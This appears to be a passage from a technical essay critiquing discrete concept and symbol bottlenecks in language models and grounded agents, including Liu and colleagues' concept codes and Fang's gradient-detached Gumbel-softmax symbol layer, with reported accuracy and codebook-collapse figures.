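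This is not a discrete bottleneck, because the prediction in step 3 is a continuous mixture of codes and step 4 adds it to hidden states that continue unquantised. The residual path is therefore the whole ordinary language model. The predicted concept also comes entirely from hidden states of earlier tokens, which the remaining layers can already use through attention, so it can give them the result of extra computation but no new information.

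The codes also have enough capacity, in principle, to encode the text itself. A quantised concept with 12 segments can carry 72 bits, while specifying four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 62.

Liu and colleagues report that their models use nearly 100% of the codes, after early versions suffered from collapse. Few codes are therefore wasted, but they could still duplicate information. They also trained a 160M model with and without the two concept losses. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 40.3% with both losses and 39.6% with neither, so the model did nearly as well when nothing tied the added vector to a concept. These experiments test whether the concept losses help, but they don't measure whether the predicted concept repeats information in the token states.

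### Cutting the gradient to a symbol layer

When a network learns its codes and its main task together, the task can ruin the codes. Fang (2026) studied this in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, using a simulated agent that learns the names of objects. A frozen video model feeds a layer with 64 symbols, and another layer matches the symbols to names from a scripted teacher. The symbol layer uses *Gumbel-softmax*, which adds random noise to each symbol's score and makes a soft choice that gradients can pass through.

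In four of five runs, training on the names left an average of 2.2 of the layer's 64 symbols in use. Higher temperatures, slower learning and other standard remedies kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but accuracy on the names never exceeded 9.2% (chance is 2.8%).

Fang's solution starts with a gradient cut, called "detach" in code, which passes the hidden vector z forward unchanged but blocks any gradient from the language side. The symbol layer becomes a fixed random projection that picks the largest of 64 outputs. A table links names to symbols by counting how often each name has occurred with each symbol. No symbol layer collapsed in 32 runs covering three image or video models and two environments.

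Fang's conclusion that language gradients cannot enter a discrete symbol layer is too strong. Tamkin and colleagues trained codes in 24 layers on a language-model loss without such a collapse, although they used a different estimator and started from a pretrained network. In Fang's comparison, the protected layer is also frozen as well as cut off from language gradients, and a frozen projection cannot collapse under any loss. Training the symbol layer only to predict the agent's surroundings would have been a better test of whether cutting off those gradients prevents collapse.

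The cut protects the codes by limiting which losses can change the weights. It doesn't change the values of the hidden vector z during the forward pass, so any later layer can still use them. Removing object names from z would require changing the layers that compute it, as an adversary does, and the cut blocks that change too.

Fang's results show that the continuous z still contains the information with the cut in place, since a separate layer learns to name objects directly from it. In the best condition, that layer's accuracy was 79.7 points higher when the teacher guided the agent than when the agent explored at random, so it must have named at least 79.7% of the objects correctly.

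Several objects often share a symbol. When the count table contains conflicting names for one symbol, a clustering step uses the video model's features to split it. With 36 objects, this raised naming accuracy from 22.2% to 97.2%. The hidden states still contained information that distinguished those objects and that the original 64 symbols lacked.
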